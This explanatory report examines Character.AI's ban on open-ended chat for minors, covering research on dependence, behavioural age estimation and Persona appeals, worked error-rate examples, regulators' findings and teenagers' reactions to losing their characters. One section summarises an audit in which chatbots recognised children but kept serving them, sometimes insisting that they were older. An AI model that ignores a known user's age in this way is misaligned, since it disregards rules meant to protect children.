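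On 28 October, the day before the company's announcement, two senators introduced a bill to bar companion chatbots for minors. Anand was already explaining the ban to Metz that day, so the bill's introduction can't have prompted it, though the company may well have known the bill was coming. Anand welcomed the bill. The company had already given up its young users, so it had every reason to want its competitors to do the same, and he told TIME it would be sad if those users went to less careful platforms.

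No regulator or court had ordered Character.AI to close chat to minors, but its announcement cited regulators' questions, and Nolan reported that the company presented the change as at least partly a response to them. Most likely, the pressure determined when the company acted, and the shrinking number of minors on the platform reduced what it stood to lose. Anand also told Metz that the company would have made the change eventually anyway, which is impossible to check without internal documents. The concern about dependence could be right whatever the company's motive, and some research addresses it.

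### What research shows about dependence and well-being

Teenagers could be more susceptible than adults to a companion chatbot that is always available. In September testimony to the Senate, Torney (2025) argued that teenagers are still forming an identity and need validation, and that companions supply unlimited praise without the friction of real relationships. This mechanism is plausible, but few studies have followed users for the months needed to tell whether it does lasting harm.

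The best evidence on Character.AI comes from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed 1,182 of the app's users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. They asked how intensively people used chatbots, how far they treated them as companions and how much they confided in them. In the follow-up, they also asked how much time people spent with others in person.

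People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to keep doing so, and they were more likely to treat them as companions and confide in them a year later. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who mentioned companionship when describing the relationship rose from 173 to 217. This fits Anand's worry that habitual chatting can turn into something closer to dependence.

People who were more engaged with chatbots at the follow-up also had lower well-being and spent less time with others. The effects were small when measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people differ from one another. People one standard deviation above average in intensity of use were 0.17 standard deviations below average in time spent with others. The part of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being that was explained by less time with others was only about 0.02 standard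 deviations, too small to notice in a single user. But an average can hide a few people who are badly affected, and a ban would mainly be for them.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact with people mainly explains the link between chatbot use and well-being, but their figures support this less clearly than the paper suggests. For intensity of use, the association that remained after they accounted for in-person contact was about 0.06, three times the size of the part explained by in-person contact. The remaining association fell just short of statistical significance, so chance could explain it, but this doesn't show that it was zero.

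The order of events is also uncertain. The study accounted for people's well-being at the start, but it measured their time with others only at the end. Someone who moved to a new town and lost touch with friends might have turned to a chatbot afterwards. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did. The study also covered Character.AI users in general, so the results may not hold for 14-year-olds.

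*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier study, ran into the same difficulty. It found that the link between using chatbots for companionship and lower well-being was stronger among people who used them more intensively. The paper suggests that heavy users may get into the habit of turning to chatbots instead of people, or that unhappy people may seek out chatbots and use them more. Both explanations could apply to the same person, and may have applied to Peralta.

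Research on teenagers relies more on what they write than on measurements. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) analyses 318 posts from a Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. It compares the posts with signs of behavioural addiction, such as disruption of daily life, use as an emotional escape and loss of control, and argues that the benefits that attract teenagers can also lead to overreliance. Such posts can show what dependence is like for the teenagers who describe it, but not how common it is, because people who use the app without trouble have less reason to write about it.

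There is also evidence of benefit. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes young people using Character.AI to recover their emotional balance, play creatively and work through difficult experiences. Some built characters from their own lives, including copies of themselves, to rehearse identities or make sense of what had happened to them. The study recommends that designers consider why young people engage with a chatbot as well as what they say to it. A content filter has trouble telling those reasons apart, since a teenager rehearsing a painful conversation may use the same words as one in danger, and a ban applies whatever the reason. The study describes what these young people were looking for, but showing that they ended up better off would require comparing them with others. Zhang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which chatbot companions reduced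 loneliness or helped users feel heard, mostly over periods much shorter than a year.

In a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, 42 percent of students said that they or their friends had used AI for mental-health support, for company or to escape from real life, K-12 Dive reports. The share of students who use it this way themselves is hard to estimate, because several students may have had the same friend in mind. The figure also covers every kind of chatbot, and it counts a student who once asked ChatGPT about exam nerves the same as one who talks to a character for three hours a night.

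The research gives Anand's worry some support, though mostly from studies of people who may not have been teenagers. It doesn't show that closing chat protects teenagers better than a low daily limit would, because no study compared the two. Character.AI's staggered cut-off could have allowed a better test of the ban. American teenagers lost chat in November 2025 and Australians in early 2026, so researchers could have surveyed both groups while only the Australians still had it. The comparison would still have been rough, since the Australians were on their summer holidays.

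## Telling minors from adults, and whether it worked

Character.AI could block only the minors it could identify, and for three years it had relied on app-store ratings and the birthdates users entered. ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) describes identifying children's accounts as also essential to the safety measures that Meta, Google, TikTok and Roblox are adding. To enforce its ban, Character.AI added a model that estimates age from behaviour, an automatic switch to the under-18 version and an appeal process run through an outside company.

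### From birthdate to identity document

Character.AI still starts by asking users for their birthdate. Anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17 gets the under-18 version without further checks, which is sensible because few adults pretend to be 15. This step misses minors who claim to be adults.

Character.AI built an age estimation model that infers a user's likely age from their behaviour rather than their face. The model assesses both new and existing users, according to the Verge report that *Character ai under 18 chat ban* reproduces. The main signal seems to be the type of character a user chooses to talk to, which is the signal EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* mentions. PiunikaWeb also lists login information, activity on the app and data from third parties, including linked social media accounts.

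A person's taste in characters is weak evidence of their age. The Kentucky Attorney General complains that the app has characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, but the people chatting with them could be small children, parents or adult fans of cartoons. A 17-year-old and a 19-year-old who play the same video game may choose the same characters, and judging by Character.AI's web traffic, many of its users are around that age.

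What users write could be better evidence, because some make their age clear, as Setzer allegedly did. The company's public descriptions don't make clear whether "activity on the app" includes such statements. Role play also makes them hard to trust, because a 30-year-old may be writing as a school pupil.

When the model predicts that a user is under 18, the app immediately moves the account to the under-18 version, so an adult flagged by mistake loses chat first and then has to ask for it back. Giving flagged users a week to appeal before moving them would have been easier on adults, but it would also have given correctly flagged minors another week of chat.

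Appeals go to Persona, a company that checks ages and identities for other businesses, including Reddit. The user first takes a selfie, and Persona automatically assesses the image quality. Its software then checks that the picture shows a real, live person and estimates their age with a model trained on more than a million images, according to Persona's product page. If the estimate leaves doubt, Persona does an identity check, taking the user's age from a government-issued document.

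Persona's *Verifying Age*, a guide for its customers, recommends asking for a selfie first and a document only when necessary, and says that no single technology is perfectly accurate for every population. Under this arrangement, most people never have to show a document, and those who do mostly look close to 18. A 19-year-old who looks younger has to prove her age, and may not be able to if she has no passport or driving licence.

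### What each step collects

| Step | What it uses | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Birthdate | The date the user typed | Character.AI |
| Age estimation | Choice of characters, login information, activity, third-party data | Character.AI, with some data coming from other companies |
| Selfie | A picture of the user's face | Persona |
| Identity check | A government-issued document | Persona, for one week |

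Most adults should never reach Persona. For them, the check mainly uses data Character.AI already had, though they may not have expected their choice of characters to count as evidence of their age. Anand said the company was also working with Google's app-store and sign-in teams to use age checks Google had already done. He hoped this would reduce how many adults the model flagged by mistake.

Character.AI says it never has direct access to the documents. It presumably receives only a result from Persona. OpenAI also sends ChatGPT users to Persona, and its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction, but never the selfie or the document.

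In a guide for Reddit's users, Persona explains that Reddit decides what information to collect and why, and that Persona handles it on Reddit's instructions. Persona says details vary between customers, but if its arrangement with Character.AI is similar, Character.AI could change the one-week limit on how long Persona keeps documents, even without seeing them. PiunikaWeb reports that limit only for documents, so it is unclear how long Persona keeps the selfies.

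NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* notes that documents and face scans make age checks more reliable but require users to share a lot of sensitive personal information. Discord, a messaging service, reduces how much they share by requiring any company that estimates users' ages from their faces to do so entirely on the user's own device, according to its *Age Assurance Update FAQ*. Character.AI could have looked for a supplier that met the same condition, although this would not have helped people who had to show a document.

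### A worked example

Suppose Character.AI has 20 million users, 2 million of them minors, and its model catches 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. These rates are illustrative, because the company does not appear to have published its own. The model would catch 1.8 million minors and miss 200,000, treating them as adults. It would also flag 900,000 of the 18 million adults. The app would therefore move 2.7 million people to the under-18 version, a third of them adults.

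The model wrongly flags many adults as minors, even though it classifies 95 percent of them correctly, because adults outnumber minors by nine to one.

A model of this kind typically gives each user a score for how likely they are to be a minor, and the company chooses the threshold above which it flags them. A stricter check uses a lower threshold, which catches more minors but also flags more adults. The table adds two more settings to the example, also with invented rates.

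| Setting | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 70% of minors, flags 1% of adults) | 1,400,000 | 600,000 | 180,000 | 11% |
| Middle (90% and 5%) | 1,800,000 | 200,000 | 900,000 | 33% |
| Strict (97% and 15%) | 1,940,000 | 60,000 | 2,700,000 | 58% |

Going from the lenient setting to the middle one catches 400,000 more minors and flags 720,000 more adults, or nearly two adults for each extra minor. The strict setting catches only 140,000 more minors than the middle one and flags another 1.8 million adults, or about 13 for each extra minor. That ratio rises because the remaining minors behave most like adults, and catching them means flagging the many adults who behave the same way.

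The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the appeal works, an adult mistaken for a minor loses a few minutes and has to send a selfie to a company they may never have heard of. A minor the system misses keeps the adult version of the app, with weaker filters and no time limit. I would therefore expect a company worried about dependence to choose a fairly strict setting, but only if adults could use the appeal.

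The example understates the share of flagged users who are adults, because it assumes the model has to find all 2 million minors. The birthdate alone identifies those who gave their real age. If half of the minors did, the model has to find the other million among 19 million people who say they are adults. At the middle setting, it catches 900,000 of those minors and wrongly flags 900,000 adults, so half of the people it flags are adults. That share rises as more minors give their real age.

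Appeals change the totals too. If one in ten of the 900,000 wrongly flagged adults refuses to send a selfie or gives up, 90,000 adults lose chat for good. Minors can also appeal, and if a tenth of the 1.8 million flagged minors did so and Persona wrongly passed 5 percent of them, 9,000 would get chat back. That is far fewer than the 200,000 minors the model missed, who are never sent to Persona.

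Character.AI could find more minors by requiring a selfie from everyone, which would be far more thorough than the check it chose but also far more intrusive. In the example, it would have to ask 17.1 million unflagged adults for a picture to look for 200,000 minors, or about 85 adults for each minor.

### Error rates that researchers have measured

Nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of Character.AI's own model. The most detailed recent figures come from an audit of other chatbots. Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity in December 2025 and January 2026. They wanted to know whether the chatbots could recognise children under 13, whom all five companies' policies bar, and whether they would then block them. (Google makes an exception for Gemini accounts that a parent supervises.)

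The researchers ran 1,050 tests. In each one, a script opened a new private browser session without logging in and typed either one message or a series of messages that a child, a teenager or an adult might write. The script then asked the chatbot to estimate the user's age. Finally, it asked for a short poem about dogs to see whether the chatbot would still answer.

The children in the tests were 5, 7, 9 or 11 years old. Some of their messages stated an age, a birthday or a school year. Others only hinted at the child's age, for example by asking for help with simple sums or a Super Mario game. After one explicit message, the chatbots correctly judged the child to be under 13 in 93 percent of cases. They did so in 19 percent of cases after one hint and in 42 percent after six hints.

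The hints worked much better for the youngest children. After six of them, the chatbots recognised the 5-year-old in 10 of 15 conversations and the 11-year-old in only one of 15. The researchers had put spelling mistakes in the younger children's messages to match their age, while the 11-year-old wrote like an adult. Most of Character.AI's minors were supposed to be at least 13, so their spelling probably wouldn't help much in identifying them either.

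The results for teenagers and adults are more relevant to a check that has to separate users at 18. The chatbots put the teenager in the right age group in 78 percent of single-message tests and in 87 percent of guesses over a longer conversation. For the adult, the figures were 79 and 99 percent. But these messages contained many clues to age that a conversation with a vampire character may lack. The teenager asked about school exams and getting onto the varsity soccer team, and the adult wanted help with a salary negotiation and dinner for a family of four.

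The figures also can't be used directly in the worked example. The audit counted an answer as wrong if the chatbot took the teenager for an adult, took them for a 12-year-old, or refused to guess, but only the first mistake would cause a minor to be missed. The researchers included teenagers mainly for comparison with the children, not to measure how well chatbots recognise teenagers.

None of the chatbots blocked a child, even one who had just given their age. Figueira and colleagues call this willful ignorance, because chatbots sometimes insisted that a user was older while replying in childish language. In one test, ChatGPT calculated from a 2020 birthday that the user was 5, then replied that it had been joking and the user was 16. It explained that someone born in 2020 would be 16 in 2026, which seems more like an arithmetic error than a policy of ignoring children.

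Another explanation for the lack of blocking is that a language model can guess someone's age but can't shut them out unless the company has connected that guess to a system that does. The researchers showed that such a connection is possible by building one into a demonstration chatbot. The five companies either had not built one or did not apply it to people who weren't logged in. OpenAI has an age prediction model for ChatGPT accounts, which uses signals such as how old the account is and what times of day the user is active. The audit could not have tested it properly because its users had no accounts.

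Character.AI did act on its age estimates, since its app automatically moves flagged users to the under-18 version. But the audit gives reason to doubt that such estimates would identify many minors who don't reveal their age.

There is less evidence about the selfie step. Persona says that Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial recognised its age estimation as a top performer, but its product page gives no error rate with that claim. Even the best of several systems could misjudge many people within a year or two of 18, so a parent can't tell from a ranking how many 16-year-olds would pass as adults.

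### What regulators found

The findings of eSafety, the Australian regulator, mostly describe the period before the new age check. In October 2025, eSafety questioned Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, and concluded that children could reach adult parts of all four services. The apps relied on app-store ratings, which gave little protection because Apple, for example, checked ages only on devices where a parent had switched on parental controls.

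The companies behind three of the apps, including Character.AI, said they suspended or banned accounts permanently when they found users below their minimum age. Chai took no action. Suspensions and bans affect only children a company has already found. In eSafety's survey of Australians aged 10 to 17, 2 percent said they had used a companion app meant for adults, which would be about 50,000 children nationally.

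All four companies made changes after eSafety began asking questions. Besides Character.AI's changes in early 2026, Chub AI withdrew from Australia, Chai limited its chats there to paying subscribers, and Nomi promised further age checks. eSafety rightly called these developments positive. It reported that Character.AI had introduced an age check, but not how many minors the check had caught or missed.

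The Illinois Attorney General announced a court notice from 40 attorneys general on 14 October 2026, two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy (*Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The states were concerned that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that users could get around them. According to Bot Mutiny, the attorneys general also said in the notice that the ban covers only users whom the company accurately identifies as minors, does not extend to Stories, and could end at any time, including after a sale.

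Every age limit depends on accurate identification, so that alone doesn't show that this one works badly. The important figure is how many minors the company fails to identify, which the states did not estimate. They did argue that, because Character.AI lacked adequate checks from 2022 to 2025, it had likely classed a significant amount of minors' data as adults'. That inference is reasonable for the years when the company mostly took users at their word, but less applicable to the check that came afterwards.

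The states have a stronger case that the ban could be reversed, since Anand himself had said that typed chat might return for minors. A new owner could also keep the ban but weaken the age check by choosing a more lenient threshold. Fewer adults would complain, and people outside the company would be unlikely to notice the additional minors it missed. The states want any buyer to use age assurance that doesn't rely only on stated birthdates. Character.AI says it already does this, so the condition would mainly make the practice binding. The threshold could still change unless somebody also checked the results.

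### Complaints from adults, and the count that nobody has

Kentucky's January 2026 complaint goes further than the joint notice. It alleges that children could still easily reach open-ended chat because the restriction applied in practice only to people who said they were under 18, which would mean the age estimation model had no effect.

In mid-November 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that users who said they were adults had received notices asking them to verify their age. Some may have been adults flagged by mistake, and others may have been correctly flagged minors hoping to get chat back. The app seems to have been flagging people who had registered as adults, unless they had all entered the wrong birthdate when they signed up.

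The same complaints show that the appeal was not working for everyone. Some users received the notice but could not find the verification option in their settings, even after logging out, clearing their data and updating the app. A community moderator referred them to a support article, which explained that the company was introducing the feature gradually. The gradual launch, which may be normal for software, worked badly here because some adults were restricted before they could correct the mistake with a quick selfie.

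These posts don't show how common the problem was, because people whom the model correctly classed as adults had nothing to post about. On 25 November PiunikaWeb reported that some American adults had never been asked to verify their age, and took this as a sign of the gradual rollout. It could equally mean that the model had already classed them as adults, since users classed that way aren't asked to verify their age.

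Tests with minors' accounts could provide better evidence, but ParentsTogether Action and Dupré ran the detailed ones before the ban. Repeating them now would show whether chat is closed to teenagers who give their real age, but not how well the model detects those who don't. To test that, researchers would need to register accounts as adults and use them as a teenager would, and an adult imitating a 14-year-old might be easier or harder to detect than a real one.

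There is no independent public count of the minors who still have open-ended chat on Character.AI. Kentucky alleges that some can reach it, and the states say the same in their notice. Some minors very likely get past any age check this permissive, but neither the allegation nor the notice indicates whether the number is a few thousand or several hundred thousand.

The company's own records might not show whether the check worked either. When flagged users send Persona a selfie or a document, the company learns how often its model wrongly flags adults. It learns nothing about the minors the model misses, because the app never asks them for proof. If the company used only the results of appeals to improve its model, the check would probably become more lenient, because the company would see only the mistakes that affect adults.

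To estimate how many minors it misses, the company could ask a few thousand randomly chosen unflagged users to verify their age. In the worked example, 200,000 of the 17.3 million unflagged users are minors, so a sample of 5,000 would contain about 58 of them. Some users would refuse, and minors would probably refuse more often than adults, so the company would have to report how many refused as well as how many were found to be under 18. Even with refusals, the result would be much more informative than anything now public.

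Character.AI should be able to report such figures. It told eSafety that it monitors its tools for detecting harmful content partly by measuring precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly, and recall is the share of real cases that the tool found. In the worked example, the age model has a precision of 67 percent and a recall of 90 percent. With those two figures and the number of people flagged, an outsider could estimate how many people the model wrongly flagged and how many it missed.

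Garcia asked for something like this the day after the announcement, when she told Bloomberg Government that the company's plan for checking ages was "meaningless without transparency". "Meaningless" is too strong, because even a secret check blocks some minors from chatting. But more than three months later, Figueira and colleagues noted that Character.AI had still not disclosed further details of its age estimation, or whether it used the system to identify children under 13.

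An age check also applies to the account, which someone else may be using. A check that correctly identified Anand as an adult, for example, would have missed his young daughter, who used his account. Surveys of children can pick up such cases. If eSafety repeated its survey and asked whether children had chatted with a character in the past month, it could estimate how many still do without relying on the company's records. The existing question, whether they have ever used Character.AI, can't show this because a teenager who stopped in 2025 would still have to answer yes.

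### Whether teenagers moved to other apps

Anand accepted that some teenagers would go elsewhere, but there don't appear to be public data on how many did. App download figures would be of limited use because they rarely show users' ages and don't include teenagers who switched to an app already on their phone. The best evidence would come from asking the same teenagers which chatbots they used before the ban and several months after it.

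The eSafety survey gives some idea of where Australian teenagers might have gone. Few had tried the other companion apps it covered. Chub AI had reached 0.4 percent of the children and Nomi 0.3 percent, even fewer than Chai. Far more had used general assistants such as ChatGPT. In all, 79 percent of the children had used an assistant or a companion, and 22 percent of those had talked to one about their feelings or challenges in their lives. That is about 17 percent of all the children surveyed, twice the 8 percent who had ever used a companion app. Many teenagers could therefore have confided in a different chatbot without needing a new app.

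Teenagers who moved to another companion app would probably have had fewer protections, at least in 2025. Character.AI directed users to support when it detected self-harm in their messages, while Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not. Character.AI had 37 people working on safety, Chai had the equivalent of six or seven, and Chub AI and Nomi had nobody dedicated to it. Chai and Chub AI also let users switch on sexual and other adult material. By late 2025, these differences mattered most to teenagers who had been using Character.AI's under-18 version honestly, because they were the easiest for the company to find and the first to lose chat.

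In Australia, those alternatives became harder to reach. Chub AI withdrew, and Chai's subscription is an obstacle for a teenager without a bank card, though it isn't an age check. The eSafety findings contain no evidence that Chub AI or Chai made the same changes in the United States.

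## Ending the chats, and how teenagers took the loss

Teenagers who had given Character.AI their real age lost chat in stages. The company announced the ban 27 days before it closed chat in the United States, a period Newser overstates as "months of warning". During those weeks it reduced how long minors could chat, told them what was coming, and worked on features to replace chat and on help for anyone who took the loss badly.

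### From two hours a day to none

Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day from 29 October 2025, the day of the announcement. The company told Fortune (2025) that the limit would "ramp down" from there. The later steps are harder to establish. An undated review on Apple's App Store complains that an hour is too little with so many characters to choose from. This would fit a reduced limit, but the reviewer may have been describing some other restriction.

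Company spokesperson Cassie Lawrence said that Character.AI had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety and was taking care to go slowly, according to *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a report from KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster. The company had announced the change in the app, on its blog, in its help centre and on Reddit and Discord to give users time to adjust. Lowering the limit on chat time over several weeks was presumably meant to do the same, so that teenagers could find other ways to spend their evenings before chat ended.

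But a single limit for everyone is gradual only for some people. In *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats*, Harrison Dupré quotes a self-described minor who wrote on Reddit about spending 13 hours a day on the app. The table compares that user with two others.

| Usual chat per day | Lost on 29 October | Lost between then and 25 November |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 15 minutes | Nothing | 1 hour 15 minutes |
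| 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 13 hours | 11 hours | 2 hours |

The first row is close to the average for the app's daily users of all ages, and the second is invented. The user in the last row would have lost 85 percent of their chat time on the first day, which was also the day they learned of the ban. The ending was most abrupt for teenagers who used characters for hours at a time, and Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, had said that such use was part of why the company felt it had to step in.

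The company could instead have started each person's limit at their usual daily use and lowered it from there. If the limit fell by a quarter each week, a teenager who chatted for 13 hours a day would take nine weeks to come down to one hour. That would be gentler, but after a month the teenager would still be spending more than four hours a day on a product the company had decided was unsuitable for them.

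Minors who had posed as adults got no wind-down unless the age check identified them before 25 November. A teenager identified in December went straight from unlimited chat to none. These minors may also have been the least prepared, because they could have read the October announcement and assumed it would never affect them.

Character.AI consulted teenagers through ConnectSafely, a non-profit, about how to announce the ban, and aimed to explain it clearly, avoid condescension and give users time to download their chat histories, according to Newser, citing the Wall Street Journal. "We wanted to make sure teens didn't feel abandoned," said ConnectSafely's Julianna Bryant. The company told its young users in a letter that it was "deeply sorry". The apology was a good choice, since a teenager could easily have taken the ban as a punishment. When chat finally closed, users saw the message "A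 new chapter begins", which was rather cheerful given that they had not chosen the change.

Minors could also keep reading their old conversations in the app, or download a copy that did not depend on the company. Some had spent months on a story, and others had told a character things they had written nowhere else, so deleting the chats would have added to the loss of being unable to continue them.

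### What the company offered in place of chat

Character.AI wanted teenagers to use characters to make things such as videos and streams rather than for companionship, according to Engadget's *Character.AI to ban teens from talking to its chatbots*. Anand described the wider plan as a move from AI companion to "role-playing platform". He said in BBC News' *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* that the new storytelling features would be "far safer" than an open-ended bot.

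The claim is plausible for Stories, because a guided plot gives a character fewer chances to answer a confession badly and gives the user less reason to make one. Nomisha Kurian, a researcher on AI safety, told BBC News that the change helps to separate creative play from "more personal, emotionally sensitive exchanges". That separation is a strength, but it is also a drawback, since a teenager who had confided in a character got nothing similar from Stories.

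The timing was also poor, because teenagers could not try Stories, the main replacement, while chat was still available. The company began closing chat on Monday 24 November and introduced Stories the next day, according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site. If Stories had come out in October, the shrinking chat limit would have pushed people towards it, and the company could have seen whether heavy users took to it.

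For teenagers in distress, Character.AI first offered lists of mental-health resources and of other online forums for young people. By 25 November it had also arranged two partnerships, which Deniz Demir, its head of safety engineering, described to KQED. Koko, a non-profit, would provide free emotional-support tools on the platform. ThroughLine, a company, would help teenagers move off chat and direct those in distress to its network of services for young people.

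These were better than a list, because a list leaves an upset teenager to choose a service and make contact alone. But Local News Matters reported that week that Character.AI was still building Koko into its chats. Minors had just lost those chats, so they would have needed the tools somewhere else in the app. The company does not appear to have published how many teenagers used either service, or whether they felt better afterward.

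### What teenagers said about losing their characters

In late November 2025, The Wall Street Journal quoted a teenager who wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days." Olga Lopez, 13, told the paper, "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots." Another teenager used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. Several said they had relied on characters when talking to people felt too hard or when they had few people to talk to.

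Lopez could still read her old chats, but the characters could no longer continue them, which may explain her complaint. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, use the term "relational continuity" for a user's sense that past exchanges remain part of an ongoing relationship. Before the ban, a character could bring up a joke from the day before, whereas afterwards the user could only reread it.

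The same idea helps explain why copying a character to another service may not help much. One user in the study, whose words the researchers paraphrased for privacy, could recreate a character elsewhere but expected that it would not feel like the same companion. Others had copied old conversations into new accounts to carry on. These examples come from users of several chatbots, so they aren't all about Character.AI or its ban.

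The posts that Harrison Dupré collected in the week after the announcement are angrier. Self-described minors blamed parents who had raised safety concerns, the company's developers and each other. One blamed fellow teenagers for not having "interacted with AI normally". The user who reported 13 hours a day thought the app had stunted their learning and social skills, but also wrote that it "kinda keeps me alive" during severe depression. They described both a reason to close chat and a reason to be very careful about how to do it.

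Some minors were relieved. One, who called the app addictive and had tried and failed to quit, wrote, "Having it taken away is for the better." Others said they had watched friends become hooked. The ban ended the chats for teenagers who hadn't been able to stop on their own, and for their friends at the same time, which a parent can't do by confiscating one phone.

Other teenagers accepted the need for protection but thought the ban went too far. In some of the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, the writers argued that young people used companion apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments, and that companies should block sexual material without closing everything. One writer had used an app to manage their mental health and then lost access for being a minor. The researchers say such accounts help explain why users wanted time to adjust and alternatives.

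Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford Medicine, told the Journal that difficulty logging off doesn't mean something is wrong with the teenager. "It means the tech worked exactly as designed," she said, in Newser's summary. Her explanation gives parents a reason to treat a child's distress as an ordinary response to losing something made to be hard to leave. Some of the distressed teenagers may already have been unwell, however, and some posts describe serious depression.

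### Why the posts don't show how common grief was

The reactions above come from a handful of the app's young users, whom journalists interviewed or found on Reddit. Reporters covering a ban have good reason to seek out people it affected strongly, and teenagers who switched to another app without much distress had little reason to post. Relief may also be under-reported, since teenagers glad to be rid of the app might stop visiting its forum too.

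Dupré's posts date from the first week, when teenagers still had up to two hours of chat a day, so they record what people feared before the chats ended. By Christmas, teenagers may have felt better or worse than they had expected.

Larger collections of posts have similar problems. Namvarpour and colleagues started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and ended with 3,930 that seemed relevant to teenagers, by 3,523 authors. They used a language model to judge whether each writer was probably aged 13 to 17, based on clues such as mentions of exams and parents. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95 percent of those the model labelled as teenage had the same label in the researchers' reference set, and the model found 74 percent of the teenage posts in that set. Nobody confirmed any author's age, though the figures are decent for sorting text. The researchers don't extend their findings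 beyond these posts to teenagers in general.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that more than 80,000 of 307,717 posts from five Reddit communities about chatbots, including the Character.AI forum, discuss the end of a relationship with an AI companion. The researchers' own check suggests a lower number. Two of them read 500 randomly chosen posts and found that 50, or a tenth, were about an ending, which would be about 31,000 posts across the whole collection.

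The 80,000 figure comes from a language model designed to flag too many posts rather than too few. Of the same 500 posts, it flagged 68, 27 of them by mistake. The researchers also defined an ending broadly, counting lost phones, failed payments and updates that changed a character's manner as well as bans. The posts come from adults and minors over several years. So neither 80,000 nor 31,000 measures how many teenagers grieved in November 2025.

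Character.AI could have surveyed these teenagers fairly cheaply, because the minors it was barring from chats had accounts and could still log in. If a thousand randomly chosen users had answered a short questionnaire in December and another in February, the company would have known, within about three percentage points, what share were struggling and whether the distress was fading. Teenagers who had left the app would have been harder to reach, and some parents would have objected to the questions. No such survey appears to be public.

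### The fear that a sudden end could itself do harm

Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the ban but thought the weeks around it could be dangerous. She told KQED that parents don't realise their children love these characters, and that a child might feel as if a best friend or boyfriend had just died. She added that at least some suicidal behaviour had been associated with abrupt loss. Clinicians gave CNBC a milder warning that cutting off dependent users could be stressful.

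Both of KQED's reports give the example of Sewell Setzer. After his death, his mother came to believe that he had been going through a mixture of withdrawal and grief in the days without his phone. Her interpretation is a reasonable basis for caution, and his journal supports it.

But the case only partly fits the warning. KQED writes that he died after he abruptly stopped communicating with his companion, though according to his mother's complaint, he was talking to the character again just before he died. His death is evidence that the days after a sudden separation can be dangerous for a deeply attached teenager. It can't show whether a slower separation would have been safer.

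Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media accepted that time limits were better than an immediate cutoff, but he wanted a more gradual one. He said the company should also connect children in distress to clinicians or online appointments, and teach parents how to recognise dependence and talk about it. "Character.AI built this problem and now they're pulling the plug," he told KQED, adding that the company was offering no support for the withdrawal it had created. A lawyer for the families suing the company also complained that it had not addressed what losing access might do to young users.

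The partnerships with Koko and ThroughLine partly address this by giving distressed teenagers somewhere to go for help, though a referral is not the same as an appointment with a clinician. Torney's request for slower weaning is harder to assess, because he also regarded companion chatbots as unsafe for teenagers, and slower weaning would prolong their use.

### Advice to families

Halpern asked California's health department to issue a public warning. It did so on 24 November, the day before the announced deadline. The California Department of Public Health's *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025) is much calmer than she was. It tells families that some young people "may experience disruption or uncertainty" when something they used becomes unavailable, and it doesn't mention grief or withdrawal. It also says that experts were still assessing what the closure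 might do to mental health. (The notice gets the age limit slightly wrong, since it says the ban covers people "18 years and younger", and 18-year-olds kept chat.)

The state agency's mild wording can be defended, because there was little evidence for a stronger statement, and telling every parent to expect something like a bereavement could have frightened families whose child hardly used the app. But a parent skimming the statement might not have realised that a child could be seriously upset. Torney told KQED that he had not heard of any other state taking action of this kind.

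Halpern wanted parents to look for emotional changes in the weeks after the cut-off, and the department encouraged families to talk. It recommended BrightLife Kids and Soluna, two services that give California families free coaching and confidential support whatever their income, insurance or immigration status. The department's suicide-prevention campaign, Never a Bother, has guidance on how to talk to young people about suicide. Parents worried about a child can also use the 988 crisis line.

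All of this depends on a parent knowing that the child used Character.AI, and Peralta's parents did not know. A parent who is unsure could ask whether the child talks to any chatbots and what they like about them, before asking how much they use them. Telling a child that the character was never real is unlikely to help much, given what teenagers said about comfort and memories. Many of them already knew that, and Namvarpour and colleagues found that knowing it did not prevent guilt, grief or distress.

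The timing made the cut-off a little harder for American families, because it came two days before Thanksgiving, when many schools close for several days. Some teenagers would have had more company than usual, but they could not have seen a school counsellor, and a teacher would not have noticed a change in them until the following week.

### No public count of crises afterwards

There appears to be no public data on suicidal crises, hospital visits or calls to crisis lines linked to the closing of chat. Such cases could have gone uncounted, because a hospital treating a teenager for self-harm would not usually record which app they had lost, and a family might not know.

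A California law requires chatbot companies to report to the health department on how they refer users to crisis services, but these reports will be of little use for studying the ban. A company makes such a referral when a user mentions suicide to its chatbot, which minors could no longer do on Character.AI once they lost chat. Its referrals of minors should therefore have fallen after November 2025, even if those teenagers were in more distress than before.

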